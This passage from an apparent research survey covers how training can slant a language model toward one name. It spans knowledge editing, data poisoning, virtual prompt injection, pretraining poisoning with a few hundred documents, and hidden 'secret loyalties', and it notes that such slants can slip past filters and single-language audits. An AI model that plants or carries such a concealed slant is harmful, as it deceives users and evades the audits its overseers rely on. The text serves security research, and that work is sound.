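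The second term protects only what is in the sample of unrelated text. If the passages are all recipes and mathematics problems, nothing in the training directly preserves the model's answers about rival kettle makers. Passages that mention Orvane can help keep the company's address and founding date unchanged, as the developer wants, but holding the model to its old reviews of the kettles would work against the edit.

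Another option is to limit changes to the weights instead of the predictions. *EasyEdit* (2023) describes FT-L, a form of fine-tuning that changes one layer and caps how far its weights can move. In *InstructEdit*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2024) tried FT-L on the older model GPT2-XL. On a 100-point scale, the model's ConvSent score fell from 40.74 before the edit to 7.48 afterwards, and its score for leaving other topics alone was only 42.86. Evidently, a small change in the weights can still change the answers a lot. However, according to *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), FT-L trains the model to predict every token of the answer at once from the end of the question. This objective is unusual, so FT-L's failure is weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning.

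An editing method called AlphaEdit uses a strict constraint instead of a penalty, allowing only weight changes that leave a chosen set of stored outputs unchanged. Liang and colleagues point out that each additional kind of knowledge to protect can shrink the set of permitted changes. If the remaining changes can't fully make the edit, the developer must accept a weaker edit or relax the protection, which is the same choice developers face when setting $\lambda$.

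### Adding pairs of answers

Fine-tuning on favourable answers about Orvane makes such answers more likely, but it doesn't directly train the model against unfavourable ones. Preference training does, if the developer pairs each favourable answer with a less favourable one to reject.

In the formula for direct preference optimization (DPO), the starting model acts as a brake, but only on the questions in the training pairs. A developer who wants to protect the rest of the model's behaviour still needs unrelated text in the training or in the tests. (Mitchell and colleagues included a similar push against wrong answers in ConvSent, where editors learned to make opinions of the wrong sentiment less probable as well as making the right ones more probable.)

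The direct evidence on preference training as an editing method comes from edits to facts and reported opinions. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, DPO was weaker than the other forms of fine-tuning, with average scores of 0.75 on Llama and 0.45 on Mistral. It also did less damage, with the DPO-edited Llama scoring 0.79 on the same politician's other positions, compared with 0.04 for low-rank adaptation. *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a version of DPO adapted to factual edits kept LLaMA2-7B's general abilities about level after 100 edits, while ROME substantially degraded them. A developer might sensibly use ordinary fine-tuning to introduce the attitude and preference training to refine it, but none of these experiments tested that combination on sentiment toward a name.

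### Later results on ConvSent

Researchers later ran ConvSent on larger models, and editing methods that worked on facts still performed poorly. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* tested eight methods on Llama2-7b-chat with its KnowEdit benchmark. FT-M, a corrected form of single-layer fine-tuning, succeeded on nearly 100% of edits in four tests of factual editing but scored 46.10 on ConvSent. ROME scored between 96 and 99 on the same factual tests and 45.79 on ConvSent. The study concludes that current methods cannot change a model's sentiment well.

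ROME, MEMIT and both fine-tuning methods scored between 44 and 50 and had a divergence of 0.00 on other topics, probably because the edits changed very little. This is hard to confirm because KnowEdit gives no ConvSent score for the unedited model. MEND scored 50.76, with a divergence of 3.42 and much more repetitive text. SERAC scored 62.75, compared with 99.1 on the small chatbot.

Zhang and colleagues raised GPT2-XL's ConvSent score from 40.74 to 65.43 with an editor trained on several kinds of edits at once and guided by a description of each task. The edited model scored 94.27 out of 100 on the measure of how well other topics were preserved. This is the clearest success on ConvSent for a method that changes the weights, because the researchers reported both the score before the edit and the side effects after it. However, GPT2-XL is far less capable than a current assistant.

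The newest figures come from Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, who made between 1,000 and 10,000 edits to the same model. On Llama3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 76.13 after 1,000 edits and 53.11 after 10,000. On Falcon3-10B, it fell from 78.07 to 70.70. Their own method trains the model once to follow edits, then retrieves the relevant edit for each question instead of changing the weights for each edit. It scored 87.25 on Llama3-8B after 1,000 edits and 85.20 after 10,000. In one example, given a stored edit that Adolf Hitler is a saint, the model describes him as a great contributor to human history. The model's visible reasoning quotes the edit, so anyone who can read it can see where the praise came from.

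| Tests | Model | Editors that change the weights for each edit | Editors that keep the edit outside the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | BlenderBot, 90 million weights | MEND 49.4, ENN 50.2 | SERAC 99.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT2-XL | FT-L 7.5, MEND 54.7, InstructEdit 65.4 | GRACE 40.7 |
| *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* | Llama2-7b-chat | MEMIT 44.8, ROME 45.8, FT-M 46.1, MEND 50.8 | SERAC 62.8 |
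| Fu and colleagues, after 1,000 edits | Llama3-8B | MEMIT 58.7, PMET 67.1, AlphaEdit 76.1 | CoT2Edit 87.3 |

Progress may have been less steady than the table suggests. MEMIT scored higher on Llama3-8B with 1,000 edits than it had in KnowEdit, although fact editors usually get worse as edits accumulate. The newer model may be easier to edit, or the two teams may have scored the answers differently. Fu and colleagues define edit success only for factual answers and report no side effects for ConvSent. They also tested Qwen3-14B, the largest model in the group, but describe its success rates as "projected", so those figures are weak evidence.

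Researchers have also changed sentiment with activation steering. In *EasyEdit2*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it to raise the share of positive outputs from 59.4% to 72.8% on Gemma-2-9B and from 55.5% to 66.3% on Qwen2.5-7B. They shifted the models' general tone and did not try to confine the change to one name. When Cao and colleagues applied Turner and colleagues' activation method to single political positions, it scored about 0.25 out of 2 on both models.

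ConvSent has become an awkward test for modern assistants. Its stored opinions come from a chatbot that readily produced claims like "I love bananas", whereas many current assistants first state that they have no feelings. An edited assistant could recommend Orvane in every shopping conversation and still assign low probability to both "I love Orvane" and "I hate Orvane". The out-of-scope questions are also easy, because they come from all the other topics rather than from topics similar to the target. An edit that raised sentiment toward every kettle maker along with Orvane might hardly show up in the results.

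None of these experiments used a model as large as those behind today's leading commercial assistants. None fine-tuned a current model toward one name with a divergence term and compared its answers about that name and about matched entities before and after training. Such a test would need to include indirect questions and long conversations, where an attitude has more chances to appear or break down. The low ConvSent scores are better evidence of the limits of fact editors than of what a developer could do with its full training process. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training shifted a model's political leanings, and studies of poisoned training data show that training can also shift a model's sentiment toward a single name.

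## Planting a slant in a model that others will use

Most of the evidence that training can slant a model toward a single name comes from security researchers, who studied it as an attack. They considered that someone might train a slanted model and publish it for other people to download and build on, or might slip examples into an honest developer's training data.

If Orvane publishes its own free shopping model, it controls all of the training. It can penalize changes to unrelated answers, test the result, and retrain until the praise is strong and everything else looks normal. If Orvane doesn't disclose the praise training, the model would have a secret loyalty, meaning an intentional and hidden tendency to advance Orvane's interests. If Orvane instead poisons another company's training data, it can't choose the training method or see the model before release, and it may get only one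 attempt. But the assistant carries the other company's name and reputation.

An outsider can plant examples in a model's training data through the public datasets and hired annotators that developers rely on. For pretraining, posting text on the web may be enough. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) note in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* that people had already used crude data poisoning against Gmail's spam filter and Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

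### Early experiments, 2020 and 2021

The first experiments are dated because they used models far smaller than any current assistant. In one, Wallace and colleagues made a language model write negatively about the iPhone. They trained it further on about 50,000 Reddit comments with some altered examples mixed in, had it continue the words "Apple iPhone" 100 times, and judged the continuations by hand. With 150 altered examples, nearly 20% of the continuations were negative. None of these examples contained the words "Apple iPhone", so a developer who searched the data for the name would not have found them. The team's detection methods easily found about half of the examples, but finding 90% required inspecting a large part of the training set.

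In the same study, generated text was harder to slant than a classifier's labels. Fifty examples that openly named a James Bond film were enough to make a sentiment classifier label every negative test sentence about the film as positive. The language model needed at least 50 examples naming the iPhone before its text about the phone started to become more negative.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, studied what a publisher with full control could do. They trained a summarizer with 140 million weights so that its summaries of news articles came out positive whenever an article mentioned a chosen name. The main part of their training objective has two terms:

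$$L=\alpha\,L_{\text{summary}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{sentiment}}$$

$L_{\text{summary}}$ covers articles without the name and is large when the model's summary differs from one written by a person. $L_{\text{sentiment}}$ covers articles with the name and is large when a separate sentiment classifier does not rate the summary as positive. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each term counts. Because the classifier provides the training signal, the publisher doesn't need existing praise of the entity, which makes the method suitable for a new product or an unknown politician.

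These two terms don't require a summary of an article that contains the name to resemble the article. In runs with only these terms, over 99% of such summaries rated positive but shared almost no words with the human-written ones. The researchers therefore added two smaller terms, one that rewards accurate summaries of articles that contain the name and another that discourages positive spin on articles that don't.

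With all four terms, the share of positive summaries rose from 41.2% to 65.3% when the name was present and stayed at about 40% when it was absent. Summary quality fell slightly for articles with the name, from 41.7 to 40.2 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary on a 100-point scale. Some company names worked better. With Mercedes, 70.1% of summaries were positive and the ROUGE-1 score was 39.3. Fame made no obvious difference. The positive share was near 70% for both Twitter and the invented name "Mark De Man", but only 49.6% for David Attenborough.

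The small fall in ROUGE is weak evidence that the summaries stayed accurate, because ROUGE does not measure truthfulness. For an article about the mounds of mining waste around a Scottish town, the slanted model's summary described "a strong sense of optimism about the future" and got a higher ROUGE score than the original model's summary (37.3 against 32.1). The slant also failed on many articles, partly because some news is too grim for a summary to be both coherent and positive.

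Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then tested how much of the slant would reach somebody else's model. Without the slant, 41.2% of summaries of articles with the name were positive. The figure was 53.7% when a developer trained a clean summarizer on data that included about 80,000 summaries written by the slanted one, and 47.6% when the developer downloaded a slanted general-purpose model and trained it to summarize. When the developer downloaded the slanted summarizer itself and trained it further on clean articles, the figure was only 44.8%. That further training removed most of the slant, which someone using the published summarizer unchanged would have got in full.

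### Virtual prompt injection

In 2023 Yan and colleagues moved the attack to a model that follows instructions. They describe the intended behaviour as if a hidden instruction joined the user's question, but only on one subject:

$$M(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the answer to } x \text{ with } p \text{ added} & \text{if } x \in X_t\\[2pt] \text{the answer to } x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $M$ is the slanted model, $x$ is the user's question, and $p$ is an instruction such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." $X_t$ is the set of questions that trigger the slant, defined by a description such as "discussing Joe Biden" rather than a list of words. The team called the technique virtual prompt injection because the model has learned to behave as though the instruction were in its prompt, when it is in neither the user's message nor the system prompt.

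They tested it on Alpaca, a 7-billion-weight model trained on 52,002 examples of instructions and answers. In the main experiment, 1% of the examples (520) were slanted ones about a single topic. They then asked the model 200 new questions about that topic. ChatGPT labelled the sentiment of each answer, and GPT-4 rated its quality from 1 to 10.

| Topic | Negative answers, clean model | Clean model openly told to be negative | Negative answers after poisoning | Answer quality, clean → poisoned |
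|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.5% | 7.3 → 5.3 |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% | 7.0 → 4.4 |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% | 7.4 → 6.4 |

Poisoning made Alpaca more negative than an explicit instruction did, partly because Alpaca follows instructions poorly. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a stronger model, gave 44.0%, 76.5% and 34.0% negative answers when explicitly told to be negative, almost the same as the poisoned Alpaca. The operator of a capable assistant could therefore probably get a similar slant by putting an instruction in the system prompt, although someone might read it there.

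Very few examples were enough to slant the answers. With 52 examples, 0.1% of the training data, about 40% of the answers about Biden were negative. With only 26 examples, 26% were. Using more than 520 had little further effect, probably because some questions, such as which president Biden served under, give no opportunity for criticism.

Yan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI was the easiest target because little had been written about it when the underlying model was pretrained, whereas people had argued about abortion for decades. If so, a model's sentiment toward a little-known brand like Orvane would be easy to slant. The summarizer results don't settle this, because slanting worked there for both very famous and invented names.

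Poisoning could also make the model more favourable toward a target. The share of positive answers rose from 82.5% to 93.0% for Biden, from 82.0% to 97.0% for OpenAI, and from 35.5% to 73.0% for abortion. The shares for Biden and OpenAI had little room to rise because they started above 80%.

### Lower quality, and filtering as a defence

Quality fell only on the chosen topic. The poisoned models scored between 5.0 and 5.2 on general instructions, compared with 5.1 for the clean model. Text-davinci-003 lost 2.1 points on Biden questions when openly told to be negative, about as much as the 2.0 points lost by the poisoned Alpaca, so the loss seems to come from the bias rather than from damage to the model.

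A user might not notice the slant. When asked about Biden's position on gun violence, the clean model listed his proposals. The poisoned model listed much the same proposals and added that unnamed critics thought he had not done enough. GPT-4 rated the clean model's answer 8 and the poisoned model's 7. After reading many such answers, the researchers concluded that people would struggle to identify the bias without consulting other sources.

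A developer can filter on the lower quality of the planted examples. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate every training example for accuracy and kept only those above a threshold. About 14 of the 520 negative examples about Biden remained, and a model trained on the filtered data was no more negative about him than a clean one. Only about 3 of the negative examples about OpenAI remained.

But the filter discarded more than four-fifths of the dataset, leaving about 9,200 examples, and it was nearly useless at recognizing praise of Biden. It kept about 106 of the 520 positive examples, or 20%, compared with 18% of the honest ones. The share of slanted examples in the data therefore rose from 1% to 1.14%. The filter did catch most of the praise of OpenAI. Still, a company that wants a model to speak well of its products has an advantage over one that wants to smear a rival, because an answer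 can be both flattering and good.

Adding unbiased examples about the same topic also reduced the slant. When slanted Biden examples made up 0.5% of the data, the negative share was 44.5%. It fell to 21.5% when the team added an equal number of unbiased Biden examples, and to 13.0% when they added twice as many. A developer could do this for a few prominent politicians but not for every name that someone might attack.

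### Getting a brand mentioned

Other experiments tried to make a model mention a name, regardless of what it said about it. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) used a method called *AutoPoison* to try to make models mention McDonald's in answers to unrelated questions. The tests altered 1% to 10% of the instruction-tuning data for models with 350 million to 6.7 billion weights, then counted the answers that contained the name. Mentions increased with the share of altered data, and the models still wrote fluently.

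This method has no target topic, so it is poorly suited to changing sentiment. When Yan and colleagues adapted it to make Alpaca negative about Biden, 10.5% of answers were negative, compared with 44.5% when the examples were about Biden himself. It would also be easier to notice, because a mention of a hamburger chain would look out of place in a reply to a user who asked for help with a cover letter.

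In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered the answer pairs used in preference training. They tried to make 22 models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever the user's message ended with a short, everyday phrase. With 3% of the pairs altered, the average increase in mentions ranged from under 1 percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B to 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Without the phrase, most of the models mentioned these subjects about as often as models trained on unaltered pairs did.

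The effect could vary widely between names, even in the same model. The share of Llama-3-8B's answers that mentioned Trump rose by 86 percentage points, while the share that mentioned Tesla rose by only 6. Fu, Sharma and colleagues suggest that differences in pretraining data and training methods may explain why some models were much more vulnerable than others, but they did not isolate a cause.

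Neither study is direct evidence of slant, because counting mentions doesn't measure tone. The phrase in *PoisonBench* is also a serious restriction, because an advertiser can't rely on users to type it, although an app that adds text to every message could supply it. The studies are more useful for showing that a brand can be planted at the preference stage as well as through instruction data.

### Larger models are not safer

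Yan and colleagues poisoned versions of Alpaca trained with low-rank adaptation and found that a handful of poisoned examples tended to affect larger models more. The table gives the rise in negative answers over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

| Weights | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.5 | 58.0 | 3.5 |
| 13 billion | 34.0 | 52.0 | 2.5 |
| 30 billion | 38.0 | 60.5 | 9.5 |
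| 65 billion | 40.0 | 67.0 | 12.5 |

In the preference-data experiments, the effect did not change steadily with model size. For six Qwen-2.5 models, in order of size from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the average effects were 8, 29, 16, 31, 78 and 54 points. For Llama 2, the average effect fell from 67 points at 7 billion weights to 12 at 13 billion. Bowen and colleagues, however, concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. Together, these results suggest that a larger model is not dependably safer. Whether it is more susceptible probably depends on the behaviour and the model family.

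### How much text it takes in pretraining

Instruction datasets are small, and companies often check them by hand. Pretraining data is far too large to check that way, but its size was also supposed to protect it, because an attacker who needed to supply a fixed share of it would have to write an enormous amount of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens,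 or 0.00016%.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they planted a switch from English to German in a 6.9-billion-weight model. The number of altered examples predicted whether the model learned to switch, while their share of the training data hardly mattered. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the switching, and how quickly varied with how the altered examples had been mixed in.

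The experiment doesn't show that 250 web pages praising Orvane's kettles would slant the next generation of assistants. A phrase that triggers gibberish can be one that ordinary text never uses, so the clean documents contain almost nothing to contradict the planted association. A brand name appears in reviews, complaints and news stories, and the honest Biden examples in the Alpaca experiment show that such text can counteract a slant. An attacker who wanted to change a model's view of a famous company might therefore need far more than 250 documents. Orvane may resemble the rare phrase because hardly anyone has written about it, but none of these studies tested this with a brand.

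Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, found direct evidence that product preferences can be planted in pretraining, although with much more text. They trained models of up to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was planted. Part of the experiment promoted one brand over a competitor in 50 pairs, such as Citroën over Renault, with the favoured brand chosen at random. Another part promoted 50 false factual comparisons. Neither part relied on a special phrase in the prompt, so any user who asked about a pair could be affected.

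The models then went through supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data, as a commercial assistant would. They still favoured the promoted products and false claims more often than models that had never seen the planted text. One told a user that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave invented areas for both states. However, an attempt to plant unsafe answers in the same way left no measurable increase in them.

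The researchers tested product preferences with a forced choice. On new questions, they checked whether a model gave a higher probability to a sentence preferring the promoted brand than to the same sentence with the brands swapped. Because a forced choice exaggerates slight preferences, the result shows that a preference lasted but is weak evidence of how enthusiastic an ordinary answer would be.

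The amount of text needed is a more practical obstacle. At 0.1% of the training data, an attacker has to place a billion tokens in every trillion. Zhang, Rando and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that carefully timed edits to Wikipedia could alter up to 0.27% of one widely used open dataset. They also expect most filters to miss comparisons of printers or cars written in plain English. They found lasting effects at 0.001%, a hundredth of the amount, but only for an attack that made the model output gibberish, and they did not test the smaller amounts on brands.

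### Whether results on older models still count

One fair objection is that these were small models with little training in how to behave. Alpaca's developers fine-tuned it on only 52,002 examples and gave it no preference training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained their models on about 5% of the text used for the full versions, and the average scores on eight standard benchmarks were correspondingly lower (51% against 63% at 7 billion weights). A current assistant has been trained on far more honest text about any well-known company and has been through much longer training afterwards.

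Results on better models partly answer the objection. Yan and colleagues repeated their attack on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, and 29% of its answers about Biden became negative, compared with 0.5% for a clean model. Asking the model to avoid bias lowered the figure to 12%, still far above the clean model's rate. The same request had almost no effect on the poisoned Alpaca, so the more capable model was easier to correct with a prompt. Souly and colleagues planted a different behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and found that the number of altered examples also mattered more than their share of the data, even when they increased the honest data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

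GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and in both of these cases the altered examples came last, with no further training that might have weakened the behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviours they planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They call earlier findings on this inconclusive.

The objection is reasonable when applied to an outsider who hopes to influence a leading commercial assistant through a few hundred web pages, because that text has to survive everything the developer does afterwards. It is much weaker when applied to someone who publishes a slanted model, because they can start from a good downloadable model, add the slant last, use as many examples as necessary, and measure the result before anyone else sees it.

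## How far the change spreads to aliases, rivals and related names

Anyone who trains a model to praise Orvane has to decide which questions should trigger the praise. An edit that works only on the exact word "Orvane" would miss a shopper who uses a nickname for the company or writes in German. An edit that spreads too far may make the model praise every other kettle maker too, which helps Orvane's rivals and gives testers more chances to notice the edit.

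### Spread the editor wants and spread it doesn't

Spread is the effect of a sentiment edit on names, topics or languages other than its target. An editor who targets a company normally wants the edit to spread to other ways of referring to it, such as a nickname, a former name, a stock ticker or a translation. If the company is the kettle maker Orvane, the editor probably also wants kind words about "the CEO of Orvane". Changes in what the model says about rivals or about kettles in general are usually side effects. When the target is a politician, side effects are most likely to reach party colleagues and opponents.

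A company may or may not want the change to spread to its subsidiaries. If Orvane owns a toaster brand with a different name, it may welcome the extra praise, or it may worry that praise for both brands makes the slant easier to spot.

A full check would put questions like these to the model before and after the edit:

| Subject | Sample question | Result the editor wants |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Is an Orvane kettle worth the money? | More favourable |
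| A nickname or former name | Are the old Pell & Sons kettles any good? | More favourable |
| The stock ticker | What is ORVN's reputation with customers? | More favourable |
| An indirect description | Is the CEO of Orvane well regarded? | More favourable |
| Another language | The first question in German, Hindi and Chinese | More favourable |
| A subsidiary | Are toasters from Orvane's sister brand reliable? | Depends on the editor's aim |
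| A rival | The first question about another kettle maker | Unchanged |
| A comparison | Should I buy Orvane or a rival? | More favourable to Orvane, with no new criticism of the rival |
| The industry | Do electric kettles waste energy? | Unchanged |
| A namesake | Who was the painter called Orvane? | Unchanged |
| Plain facts | Has Orvane ever recalled a kettle? | Unchanged |

The earlier formula for an edit's effect, $\Delta(e)$, is awkward for measuring spread to rivals, because it uses the rivals as the baseline and so hides any change in their scores. It is simpler to divide the change for the other name, $e'$, by the change for the target, $e$:

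$$\rho(e')=\frac{\bar s_{\text{after}}(e')-\bar s_{\text{before}}(e')}{\bar s_{\text{after}}(e)-\bar s_{\text{before}}(e)}$$

As before, $\bar s$ is the mean sentiment score. A good edit has a ratio near 1 for a nickname and near 0 for a rival. A negative ratio means the other name's score fell as Orvane's rose. In the earlier invented example, Orvane's score rose by 0.35 and the matched kettle makers' scores rose by 0.02, so the ratio for these rivals is about 0.06.

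### Rivals and colleagues

The best evidence on sentiment comes from the virtual prompt study. Yan and colleagues poisoned Alpaca's training data to make the model negative about one topic, then asked it the same kinds of questions about nine other topics, 200 for each. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of negative answers.

| Target | Change for the target | Changes for selected other topics | Average change for all nine |
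|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +66.0 | DeepMind +5.3, Pfizer +2.5, SpaceX +1.5, Google +1.0, Anthropic +1.0, Toyota 0.0 | +1.4 |
| Joe Biden | +44.5 | Kamala Harris +1.5, Tim Cook +1.0, Donald Trump +0.5, Elon Musk −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Abortion | +22.0 | Euthanasia +2.9, censorship +2.4, gun control −0.5, capital punishment −2.5 | +0.4 |

Steering sentiment toward OpenAI changed sentiment toward DeepMind about 8% as much, and steering sentiment toward Biden changed sentiment toward Harris about 3% as much. Most of the individual changes are too small to interpret. Harris's 1.5-point change amounts to three answers, and even DeepMind's 5.3-point change amounts to only about eleven. The OpenAI change does seem to have spread slightly to companies in general, since sentiment became a little more negative toward seven of the nine companies and less negative toward none.

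The edit may have spread further than these figures show. ChatGPT rated each answer from −5 to +5, but the published results count only answers that scored below zero. If the poisoned model's answers about Harris had dropped from +4 to +1, her figure would not have changed. The published contrast tests also cover only negative slants, so they don't show whether praise for OpenAI would have helped DeepMind.

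Fine-tuning can make a model favour names related to the target much more strongly. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to favour Catholicism. When asked for its favourite religion, the model named Catholicism in 64% of answers, and either Catholicism, Christianity or Eastern Orthodoxy in 88%.

### Other names for the same thing

The closest evidence on aliases comes from editing facts rather than sentiment. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether changing one fact also changes the facts that depend on it. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should name the same sibling when a question uses his full name, Prince Roger Nelson.

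Edits carried over well to aliases, with accuracy of at least 86.8% on these questions in every combination of model, editing method and type of fact. But the researchers counted only edits that had worked on the main name and test questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, so the models had already learned whom the aliases referred to. A model may never have learned that Pell & Sons became Orvane, in which case an edit to one name would have no learned association through which to affect the other.

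Indirect descriptions were much harder. In one test, the model had to name the siblings of "the founder of Paisley Park Records", who is Prince. GPT-2's accuracy on such questions averaged 13.6% when edited with MEND, 37.7% with ROME and 39.1% with MEMIT. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that edited models generally do worse when a question requires more steps. An edit that makes a model more positive about an executive by name might therefore have little effect on its answers about "the CEO of Orvane", even if the model knows who that is.

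A failed edit often damaged the related answer without updating it. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 questions that LLaMA got wrong after a ROME edit. The model gave its old answer to 20.5% of them, avoided answering 45% with phrases such as "a mystery", and named the wrong thing or produced unrelated text for the remaining 34.5%. Edits also damaged facts about the same entity that they should have left unchanged. GPT-2 had answered questions about these facts correctly before the edits, but its accuracy on them afterward averaged between 34% and 39%. Cao and colleagues' edits to politicians' positions did similar damage.

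These failures are partly due to the editing methods. When the researchers left LLaMA's weights unchanged and stated the new fact in the prompt, its average score across all the tests was 29 points higher than with ROME. A slant in a system prompt may therefore affect answers to indirect questions more reliably than one that a fact editor has written into the weights. The researchers did not include ordinary fine-tuning in the comparison.

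RippleEdits also used models that are now several generations old. ROME worked better on the larger ones, which suggests that current models would do better, but there seem to be no published alias scores for them. *ChainEdit* (2025) still treats the logical consequences of an edited fact as the hardest kind of spread to achieve.

### Other languages

Studies of how edits spread between languages use newer models, but they also edit facts rather than sentiment. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) defines a successful edit as one that produces the new answer when the question is translated into another language and leaves unrelated answers in that language unchanged.

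In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) edited facts in Llama-3.1-8B in English and tested the model in five languages. With AlphaEdit, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 97% of cases in English, 90% in German, 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu. This test is lenient because the new answer can be more probable than the old one without being what the model would say.

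They explain the pattern by comparing keys in the lookup table that fact editors work with. Let $k_1$ be the key for the English question and $k_2$ the key for its translation. The fraction of a ROME edit that arrives at the translated question is

$$\alpha=\frac{k_1^{\top}C^{-1}k_2}{k_1^{\top}C^{-1}k_1}$$

where $C$ records how keys vary in ordinary text. If the two keys are the same, $\alpha$ is 1 and the whole change arrives. If they have nothing in common by this measure, $\alpha$ is 0. For German, it peaked at about 0.4 in one of the earlier layers. For Hindi and Urdu, it stayed below 0.08 in every layer.

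A strong signal isn't enough if it produces the wrong change. Let $r_1$ be the change in output that the English edit makes and $r_2$ the change that the translated question needs. Verma and colleagues split $r_2$ into a part that points the same way as $r_1$ and a remainder at right angles to it, $r_2=\gamma r_1+r_2^{\perp}$. The relative error is then

$$\frac{\lVert r_2-\alpha r_1\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2}=(\gamma-\alpha)^2+\frac{\lVert r_2^{\perp}\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2}$$

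Making the English edit stronger or weaker can reduce the first term but not the second, which was the main obstacle in the tests. Training the model to represent the languages more similarly let more of the signal through, but the edits transferred only somewhat better and the model lost some general ability.

Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, report even less transfer between Chinese and English. They wrote 1,010 edits about Chinese history, literature and other subjects and then aligned them with English versions. After 1,000 edits with MEMIT, Llama3-8B scored as follows on the edited facts:

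| Language of the edits | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% |
| English | 44.4% | 75.5% |
| Both | 63.2% | 72.7% |

MEMIT's edits probably barely transferred between English and Chinese. Another editor, PMET, seems to have changed almost nothing. It left the model at 42 to 43% in Chinese and 19.5 to 20% in English whichever language the team had edited in, so these are likely the unedited model's scores. The 44.4% in Chinese after MEMIT's English edits is only slightly higher.

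Hu and colleagues found that editing a fact in both Chinese and English worked about as well in each language as editing it in that language alone. They could also give the same fact one new value in Chinese and another in English. If sentiment works this way, a company could make a model praise it in one market's language without changing the model's answers in other languages, and an audit in one of those other languages would miss the slant.

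A changed attitude may carry over to other languages more easily than a changed fact. To state the fact, the model has to produce a particular word in each language, but it can express praise in many ways and might use one internal direction for a favourable tone in all of them.

### What has not been measured for sentiment

No one seems to have published measurements of how training a slant toward one name affects sentiment toward its nicknames, former names or ticker, or toward the company's subsidiaries or executives. No one seems to have tested whether such a slant carries over into other languages, either. The evidence on rivals and colleagues comes mainly from Yan et al.'s contrast topics, which were tested with negative slants in one small model. The RippleEdits results suggest that well-known aliases would inherit a slant, but they are a poor guide to how much, because a factual answer,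 such as one about someone's sibling, is either right or wrong, while an opinion can shift by degrees.

### Why a change spreads

One explanation is that a model represents similar entities with overlapping features, so changing one also affects the others. For editors like ROME, this follows from the formula for $\alpha$, which applies whether $k_2$ comes from another language or is the key for a rival's name. If the rival's key overlaps with Orvane's, the rival receives part of the change. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise attributes ripple effects mainly to correlations in a model's internal representations. For training more generally, *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) relates them to gradient similarity, the extent to which training on two facts would push the weights in the same direction.

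The contrast topics give this explanation modest support. Yan and colleagues used a separate model to score how similar each topic was to the target. DeepMind was the topic most similar to OpenAI, Harris to Biden and euthanasia to abortion, and in all three cases sentiment shifted most toward the negative for the most similar topic. But similarity doesn't determine the size of the shift, since Harris was closer to Biden (90.0%) than DeepMind was to OpenAI (86.7%), yet sentiment toward her changed much less.

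A slant against Biden raised the share of negative answers about Trump by only half a percentage point, even though many articles mention both men. This is evidence against the idea that the change spreads between names that appear together in text. The share was 35.5% before the change, so it had room to rise or fall. Co-occurrence could still matter indirectly, because a model learns its features for each name from the surrounding text. It could also affect individual answers. For example, a question about DeepMind may lead the model to mention OpenAI, and a slant against OpenAI may then make the whole reply more negative.

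A third possibility is that the model learns to favour a category. Examples that praise only Orvane fit the rules "praise Orvane" and "praise kettle makers" equally well. The best support for this explanation comes from *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). Without counterexamples in training, its models acted for the wrong politician in 19% of cases, mostly for politicians who resembled the target. With counterexamples, the rate was 0 to 1%.

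These explanations overlap, and shared features seem to be the most basic. Learning a category is the case where the strongest feature the target shares with other names is membership of a group. Appearing together in text is the weakest explanation on its own. A sharper test would make the model more positive about one small kettle maker, then measure the change toward a second small kettle maker that no article mentions with the first, and toward a shop that sells the first maker's products and appears with it in text. If shared features drive the spread, sentiment should improve more toward the second maker than toward the shop.

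A toy model shows why examples about similar entities narrow the effect. Suppose that the amount of praise a name receives is

$$p=a\,K+b\,O$$

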